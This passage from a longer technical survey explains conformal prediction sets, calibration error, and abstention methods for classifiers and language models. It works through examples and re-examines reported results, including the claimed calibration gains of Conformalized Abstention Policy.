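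The guarantee also averages over questions. If easy and hard questions are equally common, sets that contain the right answer for every easy question and 60 percent of the hard ones have 80 percent coverage. The basic method does not guarantee conditional coverage, which holds separately for each kind of question.

### Adaptive prediction sets

LAC gives the smallest sets on average when the model's probabilities are accurate, but its sets tend to leave out the right answer too often on hard groups of questions and too rarely on easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are meant to even out these error rates. The APS score of an answer is the sum of the model's probabilities for that answer and every more likely option.

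If the second option is correct in the question with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, its LAC score is 0.65 and its APS score is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. The LAC threshold of 0.70 doesn't apply to APS scores, and the nine LAC scores can't be converted to APS scores, because APS also depends on the probabilities of the other options. The calibration questions have to be scored again with APS, and the eighth-smallest of those scores becomes the new threshold.

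Suppose that value is 0.85. For a new question, APS adds options from the most likely down until the running total reaches 0.85, including the option that brings it there. If the new question has the same four probabilities, the totals are 0.45, 0.80 and 0.95, so the set contains three options. A question whose top option has a probability of 0.90 gets a set of one. Including the last option prevents empty sets and can only raise coverage. Many implementations use a random number to decide whether to include it, which brings coverage closer to the target.

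APS uses a calibration set to choose its threshold because the model's probabilities usually aren't exactly right. If they were, APS could use a threshold of 0.8 for 80 percent coverage.

### Coverage without calibration

A model's ECE can rise from zero to a large number while its prediction sets stay the same. With two options, temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of every probability by the same factor, so the probabilities keep their order within and across questions. Suppose the nine calibration questions had two options each and the model used a temperature of 1/3, which triples the log-odds.

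| | Original model | After sharpening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest probability that enters the LAC set | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Probabilities for question 1 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.86, 0.14 |
| Set for question 1 | Both options | Both options |
| Probabilities for question 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.96, 0.04 |
| Set for question 2 | First option | First option |

The eighth calibration score still comes from the same question, so the threshold moves with the probabilities and the same options pass. If the original model is calibrated at 0.65 and 0.75, the sharpened model is overconfident by about 0.21 at both levels, so on questions like these its ECE is about 0.21 and the original's is zero. Both models have the same prediction sets, coverage and guarantee.

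Calibration doesn't make prediction sets informative either. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 on every question can be perfectly calibrated, but LAC would return all four options each time.

The 80 percent also does not apply to each individual set. Suppose half of a system's sets contain a single answer, which is right 60 percent of the time, and the other half contain every option. Coverage is 80 percent overall, but a reader who gave each single answer a confidence of 0.8 would be overconfident by 0.2.

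### Temperature scaling with many options

With three or more options, temperature scaling can reorder probabilities across questions and therefore change the prediction sets. Two studies from 2024 measured this effect. Both fit the temperature on examples separate from the conformal calibration set, which preserves the coverage guarantee.

In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) compared LAC, APS and RAPS (a version of APS that penalizes long lists) on six combinations of image classifier and dataset, with a 90 percent coverage target. The table gives their results for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100. The class gap is the average distance from 90 percent coverage, in percentage points, for the 5 percent of classes furthest from it.

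| Method | Average set size, before → after scaling | Class gap, before → after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAC | 1.62 → 1.57 | 13.9 → 12.9 |
| APS | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| RAPS | 2.88 → 4.96 | 11.7 → 7.9 |

In all six combinations, scaling enlarged the APS and RAPS sets and brought their class-level coverage closer to the target. LAC's average set size never changed by more than 0.07, and its class-level coverage moved further from the target in four cases and closer in two. Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90 percent.

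More realistic probabilities can lead to larger prediction sets because temperature scaling affects confident predictions more than uncertain ones. Suppose a hard calibration question sets the APS threshold. Its options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the third is correct, so the threshold is the sum of the first three, 0.90. A typical new question has probabilities of 0.92, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, and its set contains one option. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls only to 0.84, but the new question's top probability falls to 0.67. Its set must now include three options for the running total to reach the threshold.

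*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found the same growth with six calibration methods, including label smoothing and temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, these methods lowered ECE from 8.8 percent to between 3.0 and 4.4 percent. The average APS set grew from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5, while coverage stayed at 90 percent. Set size under LAC again showed no clear pattern.

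They also built a method that chooses the temperature to keep APS sets small. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling used a temperature above 1, which lowered ECE from 3.7 to 2.2 percent but enlarged the average set from 9.1 to 12.1 labels. The new method used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the probabilities, and cut the average set to 4.8 labels.

Short sets therefore don't show that a model is well calibrated, and they aren't always better. Dabah and Tirer found that lower temperatures made APS sets shorter but worsened coverage for the classes with the worst coverage. They recommend two temperatures, one for the confidence shown to users and another for building the sets.

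### From prediction sets to abstention

A system can use prediction sets to decide when to abstain, by answering only when the set contains a single option. A wrong answer then means that the set missed the correct option, so on average the system answers at most a share α of all questions wrongly. In the earlier example, where single answers are right 60 percent of the time, the system answers exactly 20 percent of all questions wrongly.

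Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, obtain the same kind of bound with a threshold on confidence. Their method picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers in the calibration set + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and an α of 5 percent, the system may give at most four wrong answers on the calibration set. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the system also gets the new question wrong. If the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, the probability that the system answers the new question and is wrong is at most α, averaged over calibration sets. The proof also requires that raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong answers, which holds because a higher threshold can only withdraw answers.

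The confidence signal can be any number, including one that isn't a probability. For their main signal, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once without randomness and ten more times with it. They then prompted the model to judge which of the ten replies matched the first, and used the number of matches, from 0 to 10, as the confidence. For comparison, they used the log-probability of the first answer.

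On puzzles about schedules, with 3,200 calibration questions and an α of 10 percent, the system abstained on 11 percent of questions when it used match counts and on 22 percent when it used log-probabilities. Many of the answers were long, which makes their probabilities a poor guide to correctness. On trivia with short answers, the two signals performed about equally well.

Small calibration sets led to frequent abstention. With only 15 calibration questions, the rule allows no wrong answers, and the match-count system abstained on 58 percent of the puzzles.

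The guarantee also depends on the grading. Gemini Pro graded its own puzzle answers against the reference answers, and the researchers checked 100 of these grades by hand. They estimate that the measured error rate could be up to 5 percentage points too low, so a bound of 10 percent might really be 15 percent.

### Wrong overall or wrong when answering

The bound covers the event "the system answers and is wrong" as a share of all questions. Users more often want to know how likely an answer is to be wrong once they have received it. The two quantities are related by

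P(wrong, given that it answers) = P(answers and is wrong) ÷ P(answers)

Suppose the bound limits wrong answers to 5 percent of all questions, and the system answers 20 percent of questions. Of 1,000 questions, it answers 200 and may get 50 wrong, so up to 25 percent of its answers can be wrong. If it answers 80 percent of questions, the same bound limits the error rate among answered questions to 6.25 percent. A system that answers only 5 percent of questions can satisfy the bound even if every answer is wrong.

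The schedule puzzle results show the difference. The last column below divides the share of all questions that were answered wrongly by the answer rate.

| Confidence signal | Answer rate | Answered wrongly, of all questions | Error rate among answered questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match count | 88.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Log-probability | 78.1% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

Both systems met the target of giving wrong answers to at most 10 percent of all questions. With log-probabilities, however, more than 10 percent of the answers users received were wrong.

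Bounding the error rate among answered questions is harder. The simple conformal argument no longer works, because that rate can rise when the threshold does. Suppose a system gives three answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the most confident one is wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 and then to 0.9 removes the two correct answers one at a time, so the error rate goes from a third to a half to 100 percent.

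Angelopoulos and Bates solve this with an upper confidence bound on the error rate. For a given threshold, they count how many calibration questions the system answers and how many of those it gets wrong. The bound is the highest true error rate at which that few errors or fewer would still have a probability of at least δ, a small number such as 0.1. They start with a strict threshold and lower it step by step as long as the bound stays at or below the target.

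Suppose the target is 5 percent and δ is 0.1. At one threshold the system answers 200 calibration questions and gets 4 wrong. The observed error rate is 2 percent and the upper bound is about 4 percent, so the threshold passes. At the next lower threshold it answers 250 and gets 8 wrong. The observed rate is 3.2 percent, but the upper bound is about 5.1 percent, so the procedure stops and keeps the earlier threshold.

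The true error rate among answered questions is then no higher than the target, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. Even a system that makes no errors has to answer 45 calibration questions before the upper bound drops below 5 percent. The ImageNet guarantee by Geifman and El-Yaniv, described in the first section, also bounds errors among answered questions.

Neither kind of bound requires calibrated confidence. If a system halved all its confidence scores, both procedures would halve the threshold and select the same answers. The error rates and guarantees would stay the same, but answers that are right 98 percent of the time might now have a confidence of 0.49.

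### Guarantees about the probabilities themselves

Some methods do offer guarantees about calibration. The simplest is binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of calibration answers in the same bin. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that with K fixed bins and n calibration answers, the expected ECE afterwards is at most

√(K ÷ (2n))

For 10 bins, this is about 0.07 with 1,000 answers and 0.02 with 10,000. But every answer in a bin gets the same confidence, which loses some of the ranking.

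They also prove that when confidence varies continuously, temperature scaling cannot have a comparable guarantee for every data distribution, because it never maps two different confidences to the same value. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Changing the confidences slightly so that no two questions share a value could raise ECE to about 0.5, because the accuracy at each value would then be either 0 or 1. No finite calibration set can rule this out without further assumptions.

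*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced Venn–Abers prediction, a method closely related to conformal prediction that produces probabilities for outcomes with two values, such as right and wrong. The method adds the new answer to the calibration set marked as wrong, fits the non-decreasing curve that best relates confidence to correctness (isotonic regression), and reads off the answer's probability of being right, p₀. It then repeats the process with the answer marked as right instead, which gives p₁.

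The original method also retrains the underlying classifier for each label. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced faster versions, which are more practical for large models.

Suppose nine calibration answers all have a confidence of 0.9, and seven are right. For a new answer with the same confidence, p₀ is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 and p₁ is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. With 99 calibration answers, 77 of them right, the pair would be 0.77 and 0.78.

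Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, p₁ if the answer is right and p₀ if it is wrong. Nobody knows in advance which one applies, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the two are close. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022), which applied the method to language models, explains that no method can guarantee a valid single probability by assuming only exchangeability.

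Users who need one number often merge the pair:

p = p₁ ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₁)

For 0.7 and 0.8 this gives 0.73, but the guarantee does not cover the merged value. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) overstates the guarantee by saying that the interval between p₀ and p₁ is certain to contain the true probability. A model might be right 99 percent of the time on one question and still get 0.7 and 0.8 for it, because the pair reflects accuracy over all answers with similar confidence. Vovk and Petej recommend keeping both numbers, since a wide gap indicates that the estimate is uncertain.

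*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends Venn–Abers calibration to numerical outcomes and builds prediction intervals around the calibrated predictions. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the same approach to the conformal threshold. It produces a set of possible thresholds, one of which has exactly the chosen coverage among all cases that receive that threshold. This is stronger than ordinary coverage, which only has to hold on average over all cases, but again nobody knows beforehand which threshold in the set has this property.

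## How abstaining changes the measured error

Withholding answers can lower or raise ECE even when the confidence values don't change. Two invented systems, D and E, show both effects. Each answers 100 questions and uses two confidence values.

| System | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.90 | 60 | 54 | none | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | 40 | 12 | 0.3 too high | 0.12 |
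| E | 0.95 | 60 | 45 | 0.2 too high | 0.12 |
| E | 0.50 | 40 | 20 | none | 0 |

Both systems have an ECE of 0.12. If each withholds its answers with confidence below 0.7, each has 60 answers left. System D's ECE falls to 0, because all of its miscalibration was in the 40 answers at 0.6. System E's ECE rises to 0.20, because the answers it withheld were the calibrated ones. The error rate among answered questions falls in both systems, from 34 to 10 percent for D and from 35 to 25 percent for E, so a lower error rate doesn't show whether calibration error rose or fell.

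If a rule withholds whole confidence levels, as a threshold does, then

ECE on all questions = answer rate × ECE on answered questions + (1 − answer rate) × ECE on withheld questions

For System E this is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. A threshold therefore lowers the measured error only if the answers it keeps were already better calibrated than the ones it withholds.

An abstention rule that withholds only some of the answers at a given confidence level can also expose calibration errors that had cancelled out. In the earlier example of photographs and charts, the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.8 and got 30 of 50 photograph questions and all 50 chart questions right, so its ECE was zero. Abstaining on the photograph questions raises accuracy from 80 to 100 percent but also raises ECE from 0 to 0.2.

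### Counting withheld questions as perfectly calibrated

These figures exclude withheld questions. A researcher could instead include them in the total with a gap of zero each, which makes the result the answer rate multiplied by the ECE on answered questions. For System E this is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, so the score no longer shows the harm from abstaining.

With this way of counting, a system can lower its score just by abstaining more. Suppose System E withholds another 48 of its answers at 0.95 and keeps 12, of which 9 are right. Its score is now 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024, 80 percent lower than the original 0.12, although the remaining answers are still overconfident by 0.2. A system that answered nothing would score zero, the best possible result. The 70 to 85 percent reduction claimed for Conformalized Abstention Policy therefore depends on how its trial scored withheld questions.

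The two error rates compared in the previous section also differ in which total they are divided by. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

### Selective calibration and selective accuracy

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define a system as selectively calibrated if, at every confidence c that occurs among its answered questions,

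P(correct, given confidence c and an answer) = c

Selective calibration error is the average distance from this condition over the answered questions.

Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that a system gets right. At a fixed answer rate, it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a strictly increasing rescaling of confidence can change calibration error but not selective accuracy. For System E, logistic scaling with a = 0.37 and b = 0 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.75 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This removes all of the calibration error without any abstention. The 60 most confident answers are the same as before, and 75 percent of them are still right.

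*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured the share of exam questions that seven models could answer in African languages without exceeding their error rates in English. Applying logistic scaling to each language separately lowered ECE but did not change that share.

Rescaling does change which answers are accepted if the threshold stays fixed, as *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out. A threshold of 0.8 accepts 60 of System E's original answers and none of its rescaled ones. Anyone who recalibrates a system therefore has to reset its threshold too.

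Accuracy and calibration also differ in which answers are best to withhold. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one gives the best accuracy at every answer rate. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, note that no single ranking is best for calibration at every answer rate. If a system gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, withholding one of the wrong answers raises accuracy to 78 percent but opens a gap of 0.08 between accuracy and confidence.

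### Learning when confidence is wrong

To reduce selective calibration error, Fisch and colleagues train a selector, a small network that decides which answers to withhold. They keep the original model and its confidences fixed. In one of their examples, a model estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer from a scan. If the true risk is 30 percent, predicting "no cancer" will usually be right, but a doctor still needs to know the risk. The selector should withhold the estimate when the percentage is unreliable, even if the yes-or-no prediction is probably correct.

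They prove that for any model and any minimum answer rate, some selection rule gives a calibration error no higher than answering everything does. The rule in the proof withholds answers at the confidence levels with the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. With a minimum answer rate of 40 percent, System E would withhold its 60 most confident answers and keep the 40 with confidence 0.5. This would reduce its ECE to zero and its accuracy from 65 to 50 percent.

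A selector can reduce ECE further if it uses information besides confidence. Suppose a model's confidence is accurate on 80 percent of inputs and about 0.2 too low on the rest, so ECE over all inputs is about 0.04. Suppose also that both groups contain every confidence level, and that a visible feature of the input separates them. No threshold on confidence can separate the groups, but a selector that uses the feature can bring ECE to zero by abstaining on the inputs where confidence is too low.

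The selector that Fisch and colleagues built receives the model's confidence, usually its class probabilities, and several measures of how unusual the input is compared with the training data. It produces a score from 0 to 1. Training adds up a penalty over pairs of inputs:

(outcome₁ − confidence₁)² × (outcome₂ − confidence₂)² × similarity of the two confidences × score₁ × score₂

The penalty is large when the selector accepts two inputs with similar confidence and both outcomes are far from that confidence. Another term stops the selector from rejecting everything. After training, a threshold on the score sets the answer rate, and choosing this threshold requires only unlabelled data.

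This penalty is an upper bound on calibration error, but it can be lower for answers that are worse calibrated. It uses individual outcomes instead of the accuracy at each confidence level, so it also penalizes random variation in outcomes. In System E, the average squared difference between outcome and confidence is 0.23 for the overconfident answers at 0.95 and 0.25 for the calibrated answers at 0.5. At an equal answer rate, keeping the overconfident answers would therefore give a lower penalty. The method thus has to be justified by its measured results.

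Fisch and colleagues tested the selector on data that differed from the training data. For two image classifiers, they trained it on photographs altered by rotation, contrast changes and similar operations, then tested it on types of blur, noise and weather effects absent from its training data. Both classifiers had already been temperature-scaled on clean images. For the lung cancer model, they trained the selector on 6,282 scans from a screening trial at 33 hospitals and tested it on 1,337 scans from another patient population.

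The selector's calibration error, averaged over answer rates from 5 to 100 percent, was 18 to 25 percent lower than that of standard rules such as withholding the least confident answers. Two rules that withheld answers to unusual inputs sometimes gave a higher calibration error than answering everything. Withholding the least confident answers also raised the error for some kinds of image corruption.

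Selecting by confidence had another drawback on the lung scans. The model was most confident about patients at low risk, so the confidence rule mostly kept those patients. At an answer rate of 90 percent, it excluded a disproportionate number of patients who developed cancer. The learned selector did this less, and the distribution of the risk estimates it kept was closer to that for all patients.

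Calibration errors in this study are harder to compare when they were measured at very different answer rates. Fisch and colleagues removed the cases the model abstained on before forming bins, and used up to 15 bins with at least 25 cases in each. At a 5 percent answer rate, only about 67 lung scans remain, enough for two bins. The coarser bins and the smaller sample both distort the estimate, but they affect competing methods alike when the methods have the same answer rate.

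### Learning the selector and the rescaling together

A selector can't correct the confidence of the answers it keeps. Zollo and colleagues therefore train a selector together with temperature or logistic scaling, a combination they call selective recalibration. The selector uses the model's internal representation of the input, and training minimizes

average of (score × log loss of the rescaled confidence) + λ × (target answer rate − average score)²

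The log loss is −log(confidence) for a right answer and −log(1 − confidence) for a wrong one. The final term keeps the answer rate near its target, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

Zollo and colleagues prove that combining selection with temperature scaling can succeed where either fails alone. They consider a simple two-class model whose confidence favours the wrong class on a group of outliers. No single temperature suits all the data, because the main group needs a positive temperature and the outliers would need a negative one. Selection alone also fails, because the main group is miscalibrated too. Withholding the outliers and rescaling the rest brings ECE to zero. Training the two parts one after the other can miss this solution. A temperature fitted first is a compromise between the groups, and a selector trained first may withhold the main group if that group has the larger initial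 error.

In the first experiments, the labelled examples used for fitting came from the same source as the test data. There were 2,000 for classifying ImageNet photographs and 1,000 for detecting tumours in images of lymph node tissue. Selective recalibration had a lower calibration error than every pure rescaling method in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and answer rate (75, 80, 85 or 90 percent). Withholding the least confident answers also worked well on these data.

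It did not work well when the test data came from a different source. The table gives averages over answer rates from 50 to 100 percent, except in the top two rows, where the model answers everything. RxRx1 consists of microscope images of cells, sorted into 1,138 classes for genetic treatments and one for no treatment. CIFAR-100-C contains corrupted photographs, which a CLIP model classified.

| Method | RxRx1 ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
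| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original confidence | 0.308 | 27% | 0.071 | 44% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 27% | 0.041 | 44% |
| Scaling, then withholding the least confident | 0.071 | 35% | 0.048 | 55% |
| Scaling, then training a selector | 0.036 | 22% | 0.030 | 51% |
| Scaling and selector trained together | 0.039 | 22% | 0.026 | 50% |

Withholding the least confident answers raised accuracy on both datasets, but it also raised ECE above its level with scaling alone, as in System E. The learned selectors lowered ECE on both datasets. On RxRx1 they also lowered accuracy, because they tended to reject the more confident answers, which were more often right.

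Most of the improvement on RxRx1 came from temperature scaling, which cut ECE by 82 percent without withholding any answers. Training the selector and the temperature together was better on CIFAR-100-C but slightly worse on RxRx1. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the change in data altered the best temperature for the answers the selector kept.

The Brier scores are less favourable to abstention. On CIFAR-100-C, the score was 0.165 with joint training and 0.164 with temperature scaling alone. On RxRx1 it fell from 0.140 to 0.126, but part of that fall comes from answering questions the model nearly always gets wrong, which lowered the uncertainty term, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), from about 0.20 to 0.17.

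### Answered and withheld questions in language models

Checking answered and withheld questions separately can distinguish a system like D from one like E. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, did this for 36 combinations of reasoning model and question set, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their method is trained without being given the correct answers. It learns to predict from one response whether a second response to the same question would agree, and uses that prediction as the confidence.

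One study ranked answers by confidence, withheld up to 90 percent of them, and compared average confidence with accuracy for the answered and withheld questions separately. In both groups, the two were much closer with the study's own method than with token probabilities or stated confidence. As the system withheld more answers, accuracy on the answered questions also rose more with this method than with the other two.

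Comparing averages is a weaker test than ECE because it puts each group in a single bin, but it would tell the two invented systems apart. System D's average confidence matches its accuracy on answered questions and is 0.3 too high on withheld ones. System E's is 0.2 too high on answered questions and matches its accuracy on withheld ones.

Calibration also improved much more than ranking. In a test with five sampled responses per training question, the method had a calibration error (square-root version) of 0.098 and an AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.216 and 0.656 for token probabilities.

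### Successive thresholds in video question answering

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured ECE while raising a confidence threshold. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, using up to 18 frames per video, and gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Answers with confidence below the threshold counted as abstentions.

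| Threshold | Answers kept | Answer rate | Error rate among answered | ECE on answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 296 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 0.067 |
| 0.54 | 292 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 0.062 |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 0.018 |
| 0.83 | 189 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 0.015 |
| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 0.009 |

ECE fell by 73 percent when the threshold rose from 0 to 0.71, although the model's confidence in each answer stayed the same. Like System D, the model was miscalibrated mainly on its less confident answers. The table implies that about half of the 105 answers withheld at 0.71 were right, and that their ECE was about 0.16.

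The later falls in ECE mean little. Almost all of the 191 answers kept at 0.71 had a confidence of at least 0.9. With that many answers in one bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 0.017 between confidence and accuracy by chance. The ECE of 0.009 comes from only 52 answers, one of which was wrong.

Ortiz then repeated the questions with only six frames per video. Average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80, and Ortiz interprets this small drop as a failure to recognize the missing evidence. However, calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. The error rate with no threshold rose only from 23.6 to 27.4 percent, so accuracy and confidence fell by similar amounts. At a threshold of 0.71, the answer rate dropped from 63.7 to 53.7 percent, while the error rate among answered questions stayed at about 9 percent.

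### What a fair report needs

A study of abstention should report the answer rate and the ECE on both all questions and the answered ones. It should compare methods at the same answer rate. ECE on all questions shows whether a method changed the confidences or only selected among them. Computing it requires an answer and a confidence for every question, including those on which the model abstains. This is easy with a threshold, but a model that has learned to decline must be made to answer the questions it would have refused.

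ECE on answered questions measures the calibration of the answers users receive, and the answer rate shows what share of questions the system declined to answer to reach that ECE. Multiplying the answer rate by the number of test questions gives the number of answers behind the estimate, which indicates how much of the measured error could be due to chance.

The video results show why abstention methods have to be compared at the same answer rate. Suppose a new method for the same model answered 64 percent of the questions with an ECE of 0.03. That would be worse than a plain threshold on the model's stated confidence, which gives 0.018 at that answer rate, even though it is less than half the 0.067 measured when the model answers nearly everything.

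## The trial behind the claimed 70 to 85 percent reduction

Conformalized Abstention Policy (CAP) decides whether a system returns one answer, a set of answers or nothing. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* and reported that it cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 70 to 85 percent. They compared it with two conformal methods, LAC and APS, not with the model's confidence in its top answers. None of the three methods changes the model's probabilities, so the differences in ECE must come from what each method returned and how the trial scored it.

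### Two thresholds and three outcomes

CAP starts with LAC's calibration scores, 1 minus the probability of the right answer, but takes two thresholds from them instead of one. These use error levels α and β, with β the smaller:

lower threshold = score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

upper threshold = score in position (n + 1) × (1 − β), rounded up

The right answer to a new question is unknown, so CAP scores the question as 1 minus the highest probability of any option. CAP favours one answer when the score is below the lower threshold, a set of answers when it is between the thresholds, and abstention when it is higher. With the nine calibration scores from the earlier LAC example, an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2 give thresholds of 0.30 and 0.70. CAP then favours a single answer when the top option has a probability above 0.70, and abstention when it has a probability of 0.30 or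 less.

The final choice is random, with these probabilities:

P(one answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(c × (score − lower threshold)))

P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−c × (score − upper threshold)))

The remaining probability is the chance of returning a set. A larger constant c makes the choice less random. The table uses the thresholds above and c = 10, an invented value.

| Top option's probability | One answer | Set | Abstain |
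| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 92% | 7% | under 1% |
| 0.80 | 73% | 26% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 37% | 62% |

The same question can therefore get an answer on one run and none on the next. Tayebati and colleagues do not state which threshold determines the contents of a set, but it is presumably the upper one, because the lower one would leave most sets empty.

CAP's two kinds of score can differ greatly for the same question. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to a wrong option and 0.02 to the right one. In the calibration set this question scores 0.98, but as a new question it scores 0.05, and CAP will probably give it a single wrong answer. The proof of conformal coverage relies on ranking scores that were all calculated the same way, so it does not extend to CAP's single answers.

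Tayebati and colleagues prove ordinary coverage for one fixed threshold in the paper's appendix. They say the argument still holds "under mild modifications" with two thresholds, but they do not prove this for single answers, random choices or thresholds tuned by training.

### How CAP learns its thresholds

Reinforcement learning sets α and β. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each, and every round of training draws a pair from the resulting normal distributions. The algorithm computes the two thresholds from the calibration set, applies them to the test set and calculates a cost:

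cost = (1 − accuracy) + λ₁ × average set size + λ₂ × abstention rate − λ₃ × coverage − λ₄ × diversity

Diversity measures how evenly the system uses its three outcomes, and the λ values set the weight of each term. The reward is the negative of the cost.

"Coverage" in this formula is the answer rate, or 1 minus the abstention rate. The second and third λ terms therefore combine into a single penalty on abstention, (λ₂ + λ₃) × abstention rate, minus a constant. Only the accuracy term depends on whether the output contains the right answer. The cost does not include ECE, so the training is not designed to improve calibration.

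The network learns through REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes well-rewarded draws more likely. If the network could adjust the mean of α directly, the update would be

new mean = old mean + learning rate × reward × (α drawn − old mean) ÷ variance

If the mean is 0.10 and the draw is 0.12, a positive reward raises the mean and a negative reward lowers it. When every reward is negative, each draw pushes the mean away from the drawn value, and draws with more negative rewards push harder. Over many rounds, the mean moves towards values with less negative rewards.

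### Questions, models and baselines

Tayebati and colleagues used ten multiple-choice datasets and followed two 2024 benchmarks for their metrics: *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* by Ye, Yang and colleagues, and *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* by Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues.

Five of the datasets contain images. MMBench tests perception and reasoning, OODCV-VQA tests counting objects in unusual pictures, ScienceQA and AI2D cover school science, and SEED-Bench covers scenes and objects. The text datasets have 10,000 questions each. They are MMLU (general knowledge), CosmosQA (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an event), HaluDial (choosing a reply in a conversation) and HaluSum (choosing a summary of a news story).

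The researchers gave each question four options, adding wrong ones where necessary, and then added "I don't know" and "None of the above", for six in total. A model that picks "I don't know" would normally be marked wrong, because one of the original options is correct, and the paper describes no exception. Abstention in this trial means that CAP withheld the output, whichever option the model preferred.

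The trial covered 11 vision-language models and five language models, all with downloadable weights and between 2.7 and 34 billion parameters. Six of these models appear in the main results and ten in the appendix. Confidence came from the token probabilities of the option letters. LAC and APS used a fixed 90 percent coverage target and could not abstain.

### The reductions, recalculated

The table gives the average ECE over five datasets for the six main models, with the reductions recalculated from those averages.

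| Model | APS | LAC | CAP | Reduction from APS | Reduction from LAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.029 | 83% | 74% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 0.201 | 0.166 | 0.034 | 83% | 80% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.210 | 0.179 | 0.038 | 82% | 79% |
| Yi-34B | 0.211 | 0.158 | 0.078 | 63% | 50% |
| Qwen-14B | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.043 | 78% | 72% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.338 | 0.305 | 0.075 | 78% | 75% |

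The 0.111 for LAC with LLaVA-v1.6-34B appears to be a slip. The five values behind it average 0.119, which makes the reduction 76 percent.

The claimed range fits five of these six models, but for Yi-34B the reduction from LAC was only 50 percent. On HellaSwag, that model's ECE was slightly higher with CAP (0.0522) than with LAC (0.0514), although Tayebati and colleagues write that ECE was lower with CAP for all models and datasets.

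The paper's text also gives average reductions for language models of 82.7 percent from APS and 75.2 percent from LAC. The three language models in the table average about 73 percent for APS and 66 percent for LAC. Including the two Llama-2 models from the appendix raises these averages to about 76 and 71 percent. Averaging the errors of all five models first and then calculating one reduction gives 77 and 75 percent, which nearly matches the text's figure for LAC but not for APS.

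For vision-language models, the paper's average reduction from APS, 83.1 percent, closely matches its tables. Its figure for LAC, 74.4 percent, is lower than the 80 percent average across the 11 models. The summary therefore overstates some reductions and understates others, but the tables do show a large difference between CAP and the baselines.

### Accuracy, set size and coverage

CAP's sets were usually larger than LAC's and smaller than APS's. The table gives averages over five datasets for two of the models.

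| Model | Method | Accuracy | Average set size | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | APS | 84.9% | 2.47 | 96.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | LAC | 84.1% | 1.38 | 90.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | CAP | 86.6% | 1.86 | 93.4% |
| Qwen-14B | APS | 81.4% | 2.74 | 96.0% |
| Qwen-14B | LAC | 81.0% | 1.58 | 90.9% |
| Qwen-14B | CAP | 81.0% | 1.90 | 92.7% |

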